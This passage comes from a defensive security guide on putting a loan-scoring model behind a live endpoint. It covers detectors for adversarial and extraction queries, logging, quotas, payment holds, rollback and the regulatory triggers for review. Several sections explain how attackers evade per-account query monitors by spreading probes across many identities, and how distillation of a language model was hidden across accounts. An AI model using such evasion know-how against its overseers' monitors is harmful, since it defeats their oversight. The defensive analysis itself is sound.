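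Attackers who know how such detectors work have since found ways around Blacklight and similar systems. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) proposes a second test. The system first collects similar queries using a looser definition of similarity, then examines the model's scores for them in order of arrival. Pictures from a security camera are very similar, but their scores go up and down without a pattern. An attacker chooses each query based on the previous answer, so the scores for an attacker's queries tend to depend on earlier scores. The owner can run this test even if callers see only labels, because the owner always has the scores.

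In Lee and colleagues' experiments with ImageNet photographs, the new system had a detection rate of nearly 100 per cent and a false positive rate of 6 per cent, averaged over five attacks. Blacklight's rates were 91 and 42 per cent. Blacklight did worse than in its original tests mainly because Lee and colleagues deliberately mixed in similar but harmless camera pictures. The paper defines its rates in two different ways, so the exact figures should be read with some caution. Detection took about 45 queries on average for these photographs.

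None of these three detectors was built for loan applications, where similarity is a weaker clue. Two ordinary photographs rarely match in half of their fingerprint, but two honest applicants of the same age may well earn the same salary and ask for the same amount. Honest people also try several loan amounts in a quote tool, but someone who states four different incomes in five minutes probably isn't just shopping around. The lender would do better to look for one person or device that keeps changing answers that shouldn't change, such as income or time in the current job.

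### Why many accounts defeat per-account monitoring

An attacker can evade an alarm that counts each account's attempts by using more accounts, just as with a quota. PRADA has the same weakness because it analyzes each client's queries separately. If an attacker spreads 1,000 probes over 100 identities, PRADA has only 10 from each, too few to run its test.

Banning accounts doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Li and colleagues tested an earlier detector that cleared its memory after each alarm, on the assumption that the owner would ban the account responsible. It detected the attacks but flagged fewer than 2 per cent of the attack queries. Attackers who continued from other accounts succeeded in 78 to 100 per cent of cases.

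The lender therefore has to look for links between accounts. In its report on the copying of Claude, Anthropic says the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek had shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. Some of the other operators made such links harder to find by using different types of account or by mixing their prompts with unrelated customers' requests. The prompts often looked harmless individually, and only their repetition across hundreds of accounts revealed their purpose. A lender has one advantage over an AI company, because its attacker eventually has to collect the money. Even if a hundred identities use different phones, they are likely to share some of the bank accounts that receive the loans.

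Another approach ignores accounts altogether. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, take 1,500 consecutive queries to a language model and test whether the whole group differs from past honest traffic. A program converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the detector computes

D = S(new, new) + S(past, past) − 2 × S(new, past)

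where S is the average similarity between queries in the two groups named. If the new queries come from the same mix as the past ones, the three terms nearly cancel out and D is close to zero. If many of the new queries resemble each other more than they resemble past traffic, D rises. The owner sets the threshold by comparing groups of honest queries with each other, so no examples of attacks are necessary.

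The detector wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of honest groups. It caught every group in which at least a quarter of the queries were hostile, 93.7 per cent of groups in which a tenth were hostile, and 59 per cent of groups in which a twentieth were. A version of PRADA adapted to the same test caught only 18.9 per cent of groups in which a twentieth of the queries were hostile, and wrongly flagged 7.3 per cent of honest groups.

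An attacker who sends millions of prompts to copy a language model may well make up a twentieth of the traffic at times, but a handful of loan fraudsters will make up far less. If 5 of the lender's 5,000 daily applications are malicious, a group of 1,500 contains one or two, which is about a fiftieth of the lowest share that Liu and colleagues tested. The detector also flags a whole group, so the owner must work out which callers are responsible.

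### Counting false alarms

Rare attacks make even an accurate detector hard to use. Suppose the lender has a detector that flags individual applications and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. With 5 malicious applications among 5,000, it produces about 50 false alarms a day and at most 5 true ones. More generally, the share of alarms that are genuine is

(d × m) / (d × m + f × h)

where m and h are the numbers of malicious and honest applications, d is the share of malicious ones the detector catches and f is the share of honest ones it wrongly flags. Even if d is 100 per cent, only about 9 per cent of the alarms are genuine. To make half of them genuine, the lender would have to reduce f to 0.1 per cent.

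If each of the 55 alarms takes 15 minutes to investigate, a day's alarms take almost 14 hours. Improving d hardly helps, because there are only five attackers to catch. Adding a second, unrelated check helps much more. If it confirms 4 of the 5 true alarms but only a tenth of the false ones, the investigator misses one attacker but has only 9 cases to review, 4 of them genuine.

The same detector would produce just as many false alarms on the nightly job, but staff would receive all 55 at once and could compare them before releasing any payments. At the endpoint, an alarm arrives every 26 minutes on average, day and night, and the lender has already paid the loan unless it holds payments that trigger an alarm. Holding them would delay 1 per cent of honest applicants, which the lender may find acceptable. At a false-positive rate of 6 per cent, it would delay about 300 people a day.

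### What to log

The nightly job's inputs and scores were already stored in tables, but an endpoint may keep no record of a request after answering it unless engineers configure it to. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends regularly monitoring and auditing interactions with a model, whether it is used internally or in products for outsiders. The lender can do this only if it has kept enough detail to reconstruct a decision. The periods in the table are reasonable starting points, though lending and data protection laws may require different ones.

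| What to record | What the lender needs it for | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Time, account, device, network address and the name of the credential used | Linking attempts and tracing a stolen credential | 90 days |
| The 8 answers as typed and the 12 looked-up values as they were at that moment | Seeing exactly what the model saw | 90 days, or until the outcome is known if the lender paid a loan |
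| Model version, score, cut-off, decision and payment reference | Connecting a missed payment with the decision that caused it | Until the borrower repays or the lender writes off the loan |
| Hourly totals and percentiles | Comparing with last week or last year | Several years |

The log should include the looked-up values because a credit bureau may change its records the next day, leaving investigators unable to tell why the model approved someone. It should also include the model version because an attacker may repeat a search after each retraining. Keeping the log for 90 days gives investigators about two months to look for related applications, since a fraudster's first missed payment comes about a month after the loan. If the lender deleted the log after a week, investigators would also lose most of the record of an attack that used 100 identities over 10 days.

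Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle, since a year of records at 2 kilobytes per application takes up less than 4 gigabytes. Privacy is the greater concern, because 90 days of applications contain 450,000 sets of personal and financial data, including those of people the lender refused. If the lender also logs its quote tool, it will hold data on visitors who never applied. A thief who reached the log would get all of this at once, even if the lender had limited the live feature lookup to one applicant at a time.

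The lender should log only which credential a caller used, never the credential itself. Anyone who read a credential in the log could pose as the caller.

It can also store identities separately from financial details and let few people see both. To link applications without storing phone numbers, it can replace each number with a code computed with a secret key. The same number always gives the same code, so investigators can still see that forty applications share a phone. A hash without a key isn't enough, because a thief could hash every possible phone number and look for matches.

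Copies of the log need the same care. Almeida names Splunk, New Relic and Datadog as tools that can search logs and raise alerts. If the lender sends complete applications to an outside monitoring service, another company holds its applicants' incomes and repayment histories. For an alert on the approval rate, the service needs only the time, the segment and the decision.

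## Controls a live endpoint needs

An alert on the approval rate goes off only after the lender has paid out on some false applications. Preventive controls have to work earlier, by refusing a request, hiding part of the answer or holding back the money. Each control addresses only one or two of the six properties that the switch changes. Strong credentials for partners, for example, don't protect the lender from applicants who lie.

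### Credentials and private networks

To limit who can reach the endpoint, the lender can put it on a private network and require a credential from every caller. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint guidance from seven agencies in five countries, recommends authentication, authorisation and encrypted connections for any exposed interface. RAND advises giving each application its own token, with only the access it needs. If three business partners have separate tokens, the lender can cut off one without interrupting the others.

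Applicants don't notice these controls, because the web application calls the endpoint for them. Partners may notice when a token expires and their legitimate requests start failing. Short-lived tokens make this more likely, but a thief can use a stolen one-hour token for at most an hour.

A private network doesn't stop an attacker who submits answers through the web application, and it doesn't protect credit records from an intruder who has taken over the model server. To protect the records, the lender can have the web application issue a ticket once an applicant has proved who he is. The ticket names the applicant and expires after five minutes, and the feature lookup releases a credit record only in exchange for a valid ticket. An intruder on the model server could then read only the records of the 200 or so people who apply each hour, instead of a million people's records in 17 minutes.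 Tickets don't help if the intruder takes over the web application, because he can then issue them himself.

### Checked inputs and trusted sources

The NSA also recommends validating all input. The model server can reject impossible values, such as an age of 300 or 30 years in the current job at age 25, in well under a millisecond. These rules sometimes reject honest people whose circumstances the rule writer didn't foresee, such as someone with only one name. They also accept plausible false values, such as a stated income of 57,000 from someone who earns 24,000.

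To catch an applicant who lies about income, the lender has to get the figure from another source, such as the applicant's bank or employer's payroll service. Applicants who are self-employed or don't want to share bank data need another route, perhaps a payslip that staff examine by hand. Fraudsters will choose whichever route has weaker checks, so the alternative has to be about as strict.

The lender should also compute features on its own servers rather than in a phone app. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) suggests this because knowing how a system prepares its inputs helps an attacker. In one of its case studies, researchers at the security company Kaspersky attacked one of the company's own malware detectors. They knew the detector's features but not the model itself, and got most of their altered malware files past it.

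Finally, the lender can train the model to resist false data that costs little to produce. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) describes fraud and credit models trained against attackers with a limited budget for changing their data. Attackers within that budget couldn't make a profit, but when the training assumed a budget of 10 and the attackers had 1,000, they still profited greatly. This defence adds nothing to the response time, but the lender has to know roughly how much it costs to falsify data, such as by forging a payslip.

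### Quotas for verified people

How well a quota limits volume depends on what the lender counts. RAND recommends limiting requests per "source entity", which could mean a token, a network address or a person. The lender's web application has a single token. If the endpoint allowed that token 10,000 requests a day, one person using the quote tool at full speed could exhaust the allowance in about 33 minutes and lock everyone else out until midnight. Counting by network address is unfair to students or phone users who share one, and attackers can rent more addresses.

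Counting verified people is better, and it requires the web application to pass on each applicant's identity. If each person gets five quotes a day, an attacker needs 200 identities to send 1,000 probes in one day. If a stolen identity that passes verification costs $20, he pays $4,000, which is twice the value of one $2,000 loan but much less than the $72,000 he would get from 36 such loans. If accounts required only an email address, he would pay almost nothing.

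Li and colleagues cite measurement studies that found attackers commonly use many accounts. However, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports that newer evasion attacks can get past a detector that watches each account separately by using as few as two or three accounts. Quotas work better against attacks that need a huge number of queries. According to *D-ADD*, one well-known extraction attack needs 6 million queries to produce a good copy, which would take 60 days with 100 accounts limited to 1,000 queries a day each.

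Verification slows honest applicants and excludes some who lack the right documents. It can also fail. MITRE describes two people in China who hijacked a camera feed to get past a tax office's facial recognition and fraudulently collected $77 million.

### Answers that reveal less

The lender can make feedback less useful to an attacker by returning less information or returning it later. NSA advises returning only the minimum data that a task requires. PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that reproduces MITRE's catalogue, lists ways to do this, including showing fewer results, using broader categories and rounding numbers. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, copying a logistic regression model took about 20 times as many queries when the endpoint withheld its probabilities.

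Honest applicants lose information too, so someone who narrowly missed the cut-off can't tell that a slightly smaller loan would have been approved. Lending law may also require the lender to give reasons for a refusal, and a liar can use a reason such as "income too low" to work out which answer to change.

A delay works only if the lender applies it to everyone's answer. If the lender sends approvals at once, so that successful applicants don't have to wait, and refusals the next morning, an attacker who hears nothing within a second knows that the model has refused him. The lender could also delay a random half of the approvals. With an approval rate of 40 per cent, 20 of every 100 applicants would then get an immediate approval and 80 would hear nothing until the next morning, when 60 of them would get a refusal. Silence would still mean a refusal 75 per cent of the time, and half of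 the successful applicants would have to wait overnight.

Even that does little against a transfer attack, which needs almost no feedback.

### Holding the payment

If the lender answers at once but pays later, it regains most of the protection that the morning review gave. It can hold only the loans going to bank accounts opened within the past month, which leaves staff about 20 a day to review, or five hours of work at 15 minutes each. The fraudster who collected 36 loans in six hours through new accounts would get no money until someone had reviewed his applications.

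The hold delays loans for about 20 people a day who have recently changed banks, most of them honest. Fraudsters may start buying older accounts to avoid it. Reviewers may become careless after months in which nearly every held loan turns out to be fine. The hold protects only the money, so an attacker can still use the instant answers to probe or copy the model.

MITRE recommends basing human approval of an AI agent's actions on how serious their consequences are. It also suggests restricting the agent's tools once text from an untrusted source has entered the conversation. Every message to the shop's refund assistant comes from an untrusted source, so a strict reading would require an employee to approve every refund. The shop's limit of 50 per refund is a compromise, but a hundred refunds of 49 would still cost 4,900. A daily limit of 1,000 on all automatic refunds would cap that loss.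 An attacker could use up the allowance early in the day, but honest customers would then only have to wait for an employee to approve their refunds.

### Separate caches and capacity

Separate caches prevent callers from learning about one another through response times, but they require some repeated computation. Separate capacity protects callers from each other's traffic. The lender could run the quote tool on one server and real applications on another, so that a flood of quotes can't delay an application.

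This separation slows responses. The queueing formula T = 1 / (μ − λ) gives the average response time of a server that can finish μ requests a second and receives λ. One server that can finish 10 requests a second and receives 5 takes 0.2 seconds on average. Replacing it with two servers, each with half the capacity and half the traffic, doubles the average to 1 / (5 − 2.5) = 0.4 seconds, because one server can be idle while requests queue at the other. RAND instead suggests adjusting the allocation continuously so that no user or request takes too much. This avoids this idle capacity but requires software that can recognise heavy users in time.

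Running quotes and applications on separate servers doesn't help much if both depend on the same feature lookup. A flood of quotes could still overload the lookup and stop the applications.

### Thirty milliseconds for a check

Some of these controls run while the applicant waits. Of the lender's 200 milliseconds, the network takes 40, the feature lookup 60 and the model 70, so 30 remain. A fraud check that takes 50 milliseconds would bring the total to 220.

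| Arrangement | Time to answer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A 5-millisecond check on everyone, and the full check on the 5 per cent it flags | 175 ms for most, 225 ms for those flagged | The full check never sees what the quick one missed |
| The full check at the same time as the feature lookup | 170 ms | It can use only the 8 typed answers |
| The full check after the answer but before payment | 170 ms | The lender may have to withdraw an approval |
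| A limit of 250 ms instead of 200 | 220 ms | Every caller waits longer |

With the quick check, about 250 applications a day would still exceed the limit. The lender could tell those applicants that it needs more time, but an attacker among them would then know that he had attracted attention.

Running the check alongside the lookup adds no delay, because the check finishes 10 milliseconds earlier. The check can still prevent a bad decision, but it doesn't protect the lookup from a flood of requests, because each lookup has already started by the time the check rejects the request.

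A check that runs after the endpoint answers can take minutes and compare all of the day's applications, so it can detect ten loans for the same person. The lender would have to word its approvals as conditional so that it could withdraw them if the check found a problem.

For a loan, the simplest solution is probably a slower service. Applicants won't notice an extra 20 milliseconds, and the lender set the time limit itself. There is less time to block a fraudulent payment before it completes. *Building Fraud Detection* (2026), a blog post by the software company Maplecode, puts the time available at tens of milliseconds. It says such systems need precomputed features, a small, fast model and a strict time limit with a defined default for when time runs out. It also claims that most mature systems combine a fast check with a slower analysis afterwards.

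### Failing open and failing closed

The default matters because some requests will always time out. If one lookup in a hundred takes 120 milliseconds instead of 60, about 50 applications a day miss the 200-millisecond limit even without an extra check. The lender can fail open (approve without the model) or fail closed (refuse).

Suppose the credit bureau is unavailable for two hours, and 417 people apply in that time. The model would normally have approved 167 of them and refused 250. Failing open means lending to those 250 as well, while failing closed means turning away the 167 it would have approved.

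An attacker can cause either outcome. If he knows that the lender fails open, he can flood the feature lookup and submit false applications while the lookup is down. He doesn't need to know anything about the model, because it no longer decides. If the lender fails closed, the same flood makes it refuse every applicant, which might suit a competitor or an extortionist. A single security check can have the same problem. If the lender skips any check that takes longer than 30 milliseconds, an attacker can look for an input that makes the check slow, such as an employer's name thousands of characters long.

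The lender has alternatives to both. Polleti's *How Trustly Uses Machine Learning to Prevent Fraud* reports that the payments company designs its models to cope with delayed bank connections and outdated information. The lender could similarly use yesterday's credit file. That would usually be good enough, but someone who took out nine loans this morning would look like a safe borrower. It could also approve up to 20 loans a day without the bureau's data, each for no more than $500, which would limit the possible loss to $10,000 a day. Or it could give every applicant a receipt and decide when the bureau is available again, so that an attacker could delay decisions but not determine them.

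### Rollback and emergency shutdown

NSA advises preparing automated rollbacks, which return a system to its last known good state. It also advises keeping encrypted copies of each release in a tamper-proof location, along with hashes to detect changes. If the lender kept its only copies in the model registry, an intruder with write access could replace the old versions too.

Restoring the old model alone may not be enough. If engineers have since changed the software that sorts incomes into bands, the model will receive inputs it wasn't trained on. The lender therefore has to save the model, feature code, cut-off and library versions together. A rollback also fails if the older version has the same weakness, which it probably does if the fraudster is simply overstating their income.

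The lender should stop automatic payments before it rolls back the model. If the rollback takes ten minutes and payments are still on, about 35 more applications arrive and the lender pays 14 of them. The nightly job never had this problem, because it didn't pay anyone automatically.

For major incidents, NSA recommends having a way to block suspected users immediately or to disconnect all incoming connections. Stopping payments is less drastic than disconnecting the endpoint, because it delays about 83 loans an hour instead of turning away all 208 applicants. Overnight staff need permission to take either step without waiting for a manager. They also need practice in telling a real attack from a busy night, since an attacker may want the lender to shut itself down.

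The shop needs a switch that disables the assistant's refund tool but lets it keep answering questions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, including ways to quickly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision, so they apply only marginally, if at all, to a refund assistant.

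### Keeping part of the batch arrangement

The lender can also redesign the service so that it depends less on these controls. Many applicants want a quick response but don't need every step to happen immediately.

| Design | What an applicant gets at once | How it limits an attacker | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers computed overnight for existing customers | A firm offer | Nothing he types reaches the model | New customers get no offer |
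| A receipt, with decisions every hour | Confirmation of the application | 1,000 successive probes take about 42 days | Some applicants go to a faster lender |
| An instant decision, with payment after a nightly check of the whole day's applications | A conditional approval | He can probe the model, but the money comes later | A day's wait for the money |
| Instant decisions only for small loans | A decision on a small loan | Each successful lie brings less | Larger loans wait until morning |

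If the last design uses the same model to judge small and large loans, a fraudster can practise on small ones and use what he learns on a large one. The lender should at least review large loans by hand, as it did before.

With a logistic regression, the lender can also split the calculation. For existing customers, a nightly job can add up the intercept and the 12 weighted looked-up features and store the sum. When a customer applies, the endpoint reads this sum and adds the 8 weighted answers.

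If reading the stored number takes 5 milliseconds instead of the 60 needed for the lookup, the total falls from 170 to 115, and the 50-millisecond check fits easily. The live service also no longer needs a credential for reading credit records. An intruder could steal the stored numbers, which indicate how risky each customer is, but not the repayment histories behind them. However, the numbers can be a day old, and new customers still need a live lookup. The method also doesn't work for decision trees, because their scores aren't a simple sum of contributions from each feature.

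### NIST's draft overlay

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for information systems. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue for a particular kind of system and explains how to apply them. Before a workshop in January, NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, the kind of model the lender uses.

The outline is an early draft, and NIST says its list of controls is incomplete. NIST planned to publish a full draft for comment by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027. On 20 October, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had the January outline. The page's new name follows an executive order of 29 September that told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST didn't change documents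 it had already issued.

The predictive overlay is one of four planned, and a separate volume will explain the method. The overlay assumes an organisation already applies NIST's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems. For each control, the outline states whether that set includes it, which stages of a model's life it covers, what it assumes, how to adapt it to AI and which attacks in NIST's taxonomy it addresses. The two example uses, predicting when machines need maintenance and screening résumés, cover different kinds of hosting and data. But the outline doesn't distinguish batch from live scoring, so the lender has to work out the difference itself.

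Four of the controls bear directly on the lender's endpoint:

- AC-06, least privilege, applies to people, services, models and data pipelines. NIST suggests separate identities for training, inference and monitoring, each restricted to particular data. The lender would therefore not copy the nightly script's credential to the endpoint.
- SC-05(03), on detecting denial of service, covers uncontrolled queries and altered inputs that degrade performance. It also aims to prevent a system from overloading itself through uncontrolled retraining, which doesn't concern a model with fixed weights.
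- SC-07(10), on preventing exfiltration, covers data that leaves a deployed model through ordinary use. A firewall that blocks suspicious outgoing connections won't notice a partner copying the model through 21 valid answers. NIST suggests testing where an attacker could supply data that helps him extract more.
- SI-04(02), on automated real-time analysis, calls for tools that recognise attempted evasion, poisoning and extraction, and alert the right staff.

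The standard set already includes AC-06 and SI-04(02), and the other two controls would be additions. All four descriptions are general, and NIST leaves alert thresholds to each organisation.

### Comparing the guidance

The table compares the outline with the other guidance on the six properties. "Name only" means that NIST proposes a control but has not yet explained how to apply it to AI.

| Property | NIST | RAND | MITRE | NSA |
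|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | AC-06 | Separate tokens, divided networks | Verified users, authenticated endpoints | Authentication, firewalls with lists of allowed callers |
| Inputs | Trusted sources and approved formats (name only) | Strict validation | Features computed in the cloud | Validation and cleaning |
| Volume | SC-05(03) | Limits per source entity | Limits on queries | Watching for frequent or repetitive inputs |
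| Feedback | Output filtering (name only) | Checks for sensitive data in outputs | Fewer and less precise results | Minimal data in each answer |
| Automatic action | Fail-safe procedures (name only) | Checks of outputs by ordinary code | Human approval for agents | Human oversight of new releases |
| Sharing | Partitioning and process isolation (name only) | Managed allocation of resources | Separate agent memory for each user | Isolated environments for models |

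RAND's guide is the easiest to use as a checklist, because it has separate lists for models used inside an organisation and models in products for outsiders, and it matches each control to specific threats. The lender's endpoint needs both lists, since it runs on a private network but serves the public. NSA's 2024 guidance predates several of the attacks on caches and reasoning models. It is meant for organisations that run systems someone else developed, but its advice on exposed interfaces applies just as well to a lender that trained its own model.

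The documents also differ on what request limits are for. RAND lists them as protection against overload and abuse of business processes, but not against model theft. PromptRiskDB shows that MITRE's catalogue also recommends them against black-box evasion and model copying. The purpose affects the limit the lender chooses. One request per second per person might keep the server responsive, but it would let an attacker finish 1,000 probes in about 17 minutes.

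## What to reassess before the switch

The lender's nightly job passed a security and risk review before it went into service. The endpoint uses the same model with the same weights, and some of the review's findings still apply to it, but many of the others depended on the model running as a nightly job.

### What unchanged weights can justify

The lender doesn't need to repeat any checks that concerned only the weights and the training data, such as where the data came from, whether the model treats similar applicants alike and how well it predicts default on past loans. Those results don't depend on when the model runs. A limited review is also more practical because live services change constantly. If every change required a full review, engineers would have a reason to postpone security updates or to describe large changes as small ones. NIST expects the controls for AI systems to be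 largely similar to those for any other software (*Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions*, slides, April 2026), so the lender can probably use much of its ordinary procedure for software changes.

The case for a full review is that the original reviewers accepted some risks because the system ran only nightly. They may have tolerated false income figures because staff would look at every approval, and ignored repeated-query attacks because 1,000 rounds, at one a night, would have taken 2.7 years. They may not have written down either assumption.

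The model's scores can change after the switch even with the same weights, because the endpoint prepares its features with new code. If the nightly script counts missed payments over the past 12 months and the live lookup counts them since January, the same applicant can get two different decisions.

A limited review can also miss risks that come from a combination of changes. Suppose one reviewer considers only the faster answers and another considers only the loss of the morning review. The first sees little danger because he assumes that staff will catch false applications, and the second because she assumes that attackers can't find out which lies work. Both would approve a system that lets an attacker find a lie that works and use it to collect several loans on the same day.

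The lender can therefore keep its findings on training data and accuracy as long as both versions give the same scores, but it needs a new approval for the system as a whole.

### Choosing a limited or a full review

The lender can decide how much to review by comparing the old and new systems on the six properties: reach, control over inputs, feedback delay, number of queries, action without review, and sharing of a running service. A property counts as changed if the difference would alter an answer in the old threat model.

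- If no property has changed, the lender records the change and scans the new software for known flaws.
- If one property other than review has changed, it carries out a limited review of that property and of every attack that depends on it.
- If two or more properties have changed, or if decisions take effect without review for the first time, it carries out a full review, with a new threat model and new security tests for the whole system.

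| Change | Properties affected | Review |
|---|---|---|
| An updated model server with the same callers and permissions | None | Record and scan |
| An hourly loan job, with the same daily quota and staff review | Feedback delay | Limited |
| The applicant's phone location as a new live feature | Control over inputs | Limited |
| Public lookup of an insurer's precomputed flood scores | Reach | Limited, mainly on copying |
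| A shop assistant that issues refunds it used to propose | Action without review | Full |
| The lender's move to an endpoint with automatic payment | All except control over inputs | Full |

The threshold of two is a judgement, not a standard. A cautious organisation could do a full review after any change, but it should expect to do many more reviews. The lender should also count all the small changes made since the last full review. Suppose it made the job hourly in March and dropped the staff review in June. If it compared June only with March, it would miss that feedback used to take a day.

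### Binding duties

None of the laws, standards or guidance documents covered here mentions a move from batch scoring to a live endpoint. Their triggers for reassessment are broader, so the lender has to decide whether its switch meets them.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires an impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people (Article 35). The organisation must also, where necessary, review whether the processing still follows that assessment, at least when the risk changes (Article 35(11)).

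The relevant risk here is the risk to applicants. A live credential that could expose a million credit records and a new 90-day log of people's finances both change that risk, so the lender should review its assessment before the switch. A fraudster taking $72,000 from the lender doesn't by itself change the risk to applicants. Automatic refusals can harm them, but the switch doesn't introduce that risk because nobody reviewed refusals under the nightly job either.

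The EU AI Act is also binding, but an amendment has delayed its duties for high-risk systems. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. National Law Review reports that the amendment moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

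Once those duties apply, the lender will have to decide whether a change is a "substantial modification", because Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) for any that is. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

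The lender's purpose stays the same, because the model still decides who gets a loan. But removing the morning review affects human oversight and opening an endpoint affects cybersecurity. Both are high-risk requirements, so the switch would probably qualify as a substantial modification. The Act's wording leaves room for a lender that had replaced every lost control to argue that it still complies and that nothing relevant has changed. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on substantial modification among the European Commission's planned guidance, and these may help to settle the question. A lender that expects to move to real time can avoid much of the problem by describing the endpoint in its first assessment.

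The timing of the switch may also affect whether the system is exempt from the high-risk duties. As originally adopted, Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the duties began, until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the amendment clarifies the scope of this exemption. If the design condition still applies, a nightly batch system could be exempt in December 2027 and lose the exemption when its owner moves it to an endpoint in 2028.

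The Act puts most high-risk duties on the provider, usually the company that developed the system. A lender that bought its model may take on those duties if it substantially modifies the system, as datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The lender can also become the provider by changing the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, for example by using an ad-targeting model to decide who gets a loan. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, likewise distinguishes changes that trigger new obligations from substantial modifications of high-risk systems.

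### Standards and guidance

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard, EN 304 223. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. Adoption doesn't make it law, so the lender has to follow it only if a law or contract requires it, or if the lender claims to meet the standard.

The standard recommends ("should") that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. ETSI doesn't define "major", so a team could argue that an update with the same weights is minor. But another provision requires ("shall") developers and operators to carry out threat modelling and risk management when they introduce or update a setting or configuration option at any stage. A new way of serving the model very probably falls under that provision, even if the update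 is minor.

A third provision, which fits the lender even better, requires developers or operators to design, verify and maintain technical measures to support human oversight where it serves as a risk control. If the old approval relied on the morning review, the lender can remove the review and still claim to meet the standard only if it shows that it no longer relies on that control or that a new form of oversight works.

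NIST's guidance is voluntary for a private lender and still unfinished. Three controls in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), the January outline for predictive AI, concern change:

- CM-04, on impact analyses, warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. It extends the analysis to infrastructure, machine-learning libraries, containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run) and the data pipeline.
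- RA-05, on vulnerability scanning, proposes scans at deployment, after "significant AI model or pipeline changes", and at intervals that the organisation chooses.
- SA-11(02), on threat modelling, expects developers to update their understanding of the threats from development to deployment. It suggests extra attention to the services that support the model.

CM-04 applies most clearly, because the switch changes everything on its list. NIST doesn't define "significant" in RA-05, but the lender can avoid arguing over the word by treating the endpoint as a new deployment, which requires a scan anyway. SA-11(02), which covers threat modelling, is the only one of the three that isn't in NIST's standard set for moderate-impact systems. This is unfortunate because anyone moving from batch to real time needs a new threat model more than a new scan. NIST lets organisations borrow "as many – or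 as few" of the overlay's suggestions as suit them.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile is no further along. It applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of security outcomes, to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), and accepted comments until 30 January 2026. At working sessions in April and May, participants were still discussing whether the profile should rank its recommendations by priority. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), published in August, lists AI attack surfaces and governance among the main themes of the January workshop. NIST had planned a fuller public draft for 2026. Its project page for the profile gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". The lender can take ideas from the drafts but shouldn't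 cite the profile as a finished standard.

Many American banks still have procedures based on SR 11-7, the model risk guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced SR 11-7's replacement on 17 April and also withdrew separate 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. The FDIC, the third federal bank regulator, joined in the new guidance.

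The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. When a bank extends a model's use beyond the original application, the guidance recommends further analysis and a review of existing controls. It also ties a model's risk to how much its output matters to business decisions, and the output matters more when nobody checks it before a loan is paid out. That holds even if the lender's team says that deciding loans was the original application.

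The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. If the lender's average loan is $2,000, it lends about $4 million a day, or $1.5 billion a year, so it is probably far below that size. The guidance also excludes generative AI, so it wouldn't cover an assistant like the shop's refund assistant even if a bank ran it. The OCC says the regulators plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative models.

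### A review in seven steps

The lender can meet most of these expectations with one procedure. For each step, the table lists the evidence to keep and the condition for passing.

| Step | Evidence | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Redraw the data flow | Diagrams of both versions, and a list of checks that only the old one had | Every lost check has a replacement, or a named manager has accepted its loss |
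| 2. List callers and credentials | Everyone who can supply an input or see an output, and what each credential permits | Each credential belongs to one caller, allows only what that caller needs, and stops working when staff revoke it |
| 3. Recalculate rounds and volume | The time and cost of the cheapest known search under the proposed quotas | The search costs more than it could earn, or other controls keep the loss within a set limit |
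| 4. Retest against adaptive queries | Success rates of testers who see only what real callers see | The rate is below a limit set before the test |
| 5. Load-test with costly inputs | Response times and costs in normal use, in a flood, and with the slowest inputs testers can find | Honest callers get answers in time and costs stay under the cap, or the service fails in the planned way |
| 6. Rehearse detection and rollback | A timed record of a surprise exercise | Staff stop payments within the loss limit and restore a complete older version |
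| 7. Assign owners | A person and a deputy for each control, alarm and remaining risk | All have accepted in writing, and nobody approves their own work |

The first three steps take place mostly on paper and come first because they can show, before the lender pays for any tests, that the design has to change. The next three need a working copy of the endpoint that can't make payments. NIST lists separate test environments among its proposed controls, though it hasn't yet explained how to adapt them to AI.

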